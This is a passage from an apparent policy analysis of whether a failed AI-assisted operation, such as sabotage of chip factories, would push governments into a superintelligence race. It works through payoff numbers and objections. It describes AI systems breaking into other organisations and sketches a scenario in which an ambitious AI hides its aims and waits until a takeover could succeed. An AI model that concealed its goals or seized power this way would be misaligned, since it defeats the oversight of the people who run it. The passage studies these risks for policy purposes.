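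The answer would also change if a government seized the failed company's system or stole a copy, because its cost of racing might fall from 20 to 5. Racing would then be worth 7, even with *q* at 0.4 and no known rival. But if every government expected every new system to leak, the prize for coming first would also shrink, because nobody could keep the lead.

The worked example also leaves out useful choices. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself better able to withstand whatever AI its rivals build, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. In the example, this would reduce the 18 points that a government loses by staying out. A frightened government would prefer staying out to racing only if that loss fell below 8.

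### Are governments racing already?

If states are already racing as hard as they can, a failed operation cannot add much. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments' hope of military dominance through AI was feeding a "bitter race", and that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were under way. Brundage thinks competition has already made companies cut corners. He writes that they used to hold some finished models back for many months, and now often give outside testers days or weeks.

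Spending figures support this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, or about $120 billion a year in today's economy. The companies behind Stargate alone planned to spend up to $125 billion a year. A government that took over AI after a failed operation might therefore add less money than expected.

But a commercial race differs from a state race. In December 2024, an official commission had just recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though Katzke and Futerman thought the idea had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. Most policymakers wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which does not require a crash programme to build superintelligence.

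Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also doubt that the two governments are racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. Their evidence covers only public behaviour. They note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies, which gain from it, and warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to be widely believed that a race is under way. A botched American operation against Chinese chip factories would make that much easier to believe.

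The Soviet bomb project shows that a government already working on a technology can still respond strongly to a shock. A failed AI operation might change how much governments spend on AI less than it changes who directs the work, how much of it they keep secret and how much safety testing they skip.

Kreps offers another reason to expect an effect. She thinks the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know little about one another's abilities and can easily misjudge them. She would prefer fast progress that rivals can observe. A botched secret operation would do nearly the opposite. It would show outsiders that somebody was further ahead than they had thought, but leave them guessing about what else that actor could do. A detailed public investigation, like METR's after the July breach, could reduce this uncertainty.

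The objection is therefore strongest where competition is already intense. In the simple version of the worked example, a government that expects its rival to race will race even before the operation, because its payoff is −4 if it races and −6 if it doesn't. The operation changes only how much danger the government will accept.

### Can an AI be strong enough to impress and weak enough to fail?

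Another objection is that governments may never see a failed attempt damaging enough to frighten them. A weak AI could not do that much damage, and a strong enough one would succeed, leaving nobody in a position to race. If the range of ability between the two is narrow, developers might pass through it in a few months. An AI within that range that had ambitions of its own might also see that it could fail, and wait. Developers would meanwhile correct the systems that misbehaved clumsily, so the systems that remained might be the ones that wait.

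This argument works better against an AI acting alone than against a pivotal act. In a pivotal act people choose the moment, and they may choose badly under the pressure to act first that Critch describes. They might launch an operation they thought was unlikely to succeed because they expected a worse outcome if they waited. An employee could expose them however clever the AI was, and a single mistake about a country's defences could leave the operation half finished.

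AI systems' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, yet they misunderstood their own test. A system that got into chip factories might be just as confused about how quickly armies would react. The more skills a power grab requires, the more likely the system is to lack one of them, and the more room there is for an attempt that looks impressive but fails.

Several developers may also pass through the range one after another, if Yudkowsky is right that rivals soon catch up with the leader. If each of five developers spent six months there, with a 1% chance of an attempt in any month, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 26%. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a narrow range does not make the chance of an attempt negligible.

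The objection does weaken the worked example. If AI can confer decisive power, more of the serious attempts should succeed, so a failure is less likely than the example assumes. Lowering the probability of failure in that case from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the updated belief that AI can confer decisive power from 0.6 to about 0.33. Racing is then worth only 6.7, even if officials think the AI obeyed its owners. Officials in a hurry might miss this, much as the American public inferred a whole missile force from one satellite.

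### Would governments blame the group or the technology?

Governments may treat a failed operation as the work of criminals and learn little about AI from it. That is probably why the break-ins that hackers carried out with AI before July 2026 drew so little response.

In the worked example, the result depends on how much credit officials give the AI. If they decide that any skilled saboteurs could have burned the factories, a partial success is equally likely whether or not AI can confer decisive power, and *p* stays at 0.2. The operation then does nothing to start a race over AI, although the attacked governments might still build up in other ways, as Iraq did after Osirak.

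Officials might also accept that the AI was powerful and blame its owners for being reckless. This could encourage a race, because it suggests that a more careful owner would have kept control. In the example, *q* stays at 0.1, *p* rises to 0.6, and racing is worth 28. The American letters after the July breach tended toward this view. The complaint in most of them was that OpenAI had supervised its agents badly and noticed the break-in late, which are faults a government might think it could avoid.

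The nationality of the group matters too. Blaming an American company would let Washington close the case with arrests. Chinese officials could blame the same company and still conclude that people in the United States had the means to disable China's AI industry and had tried to do it.
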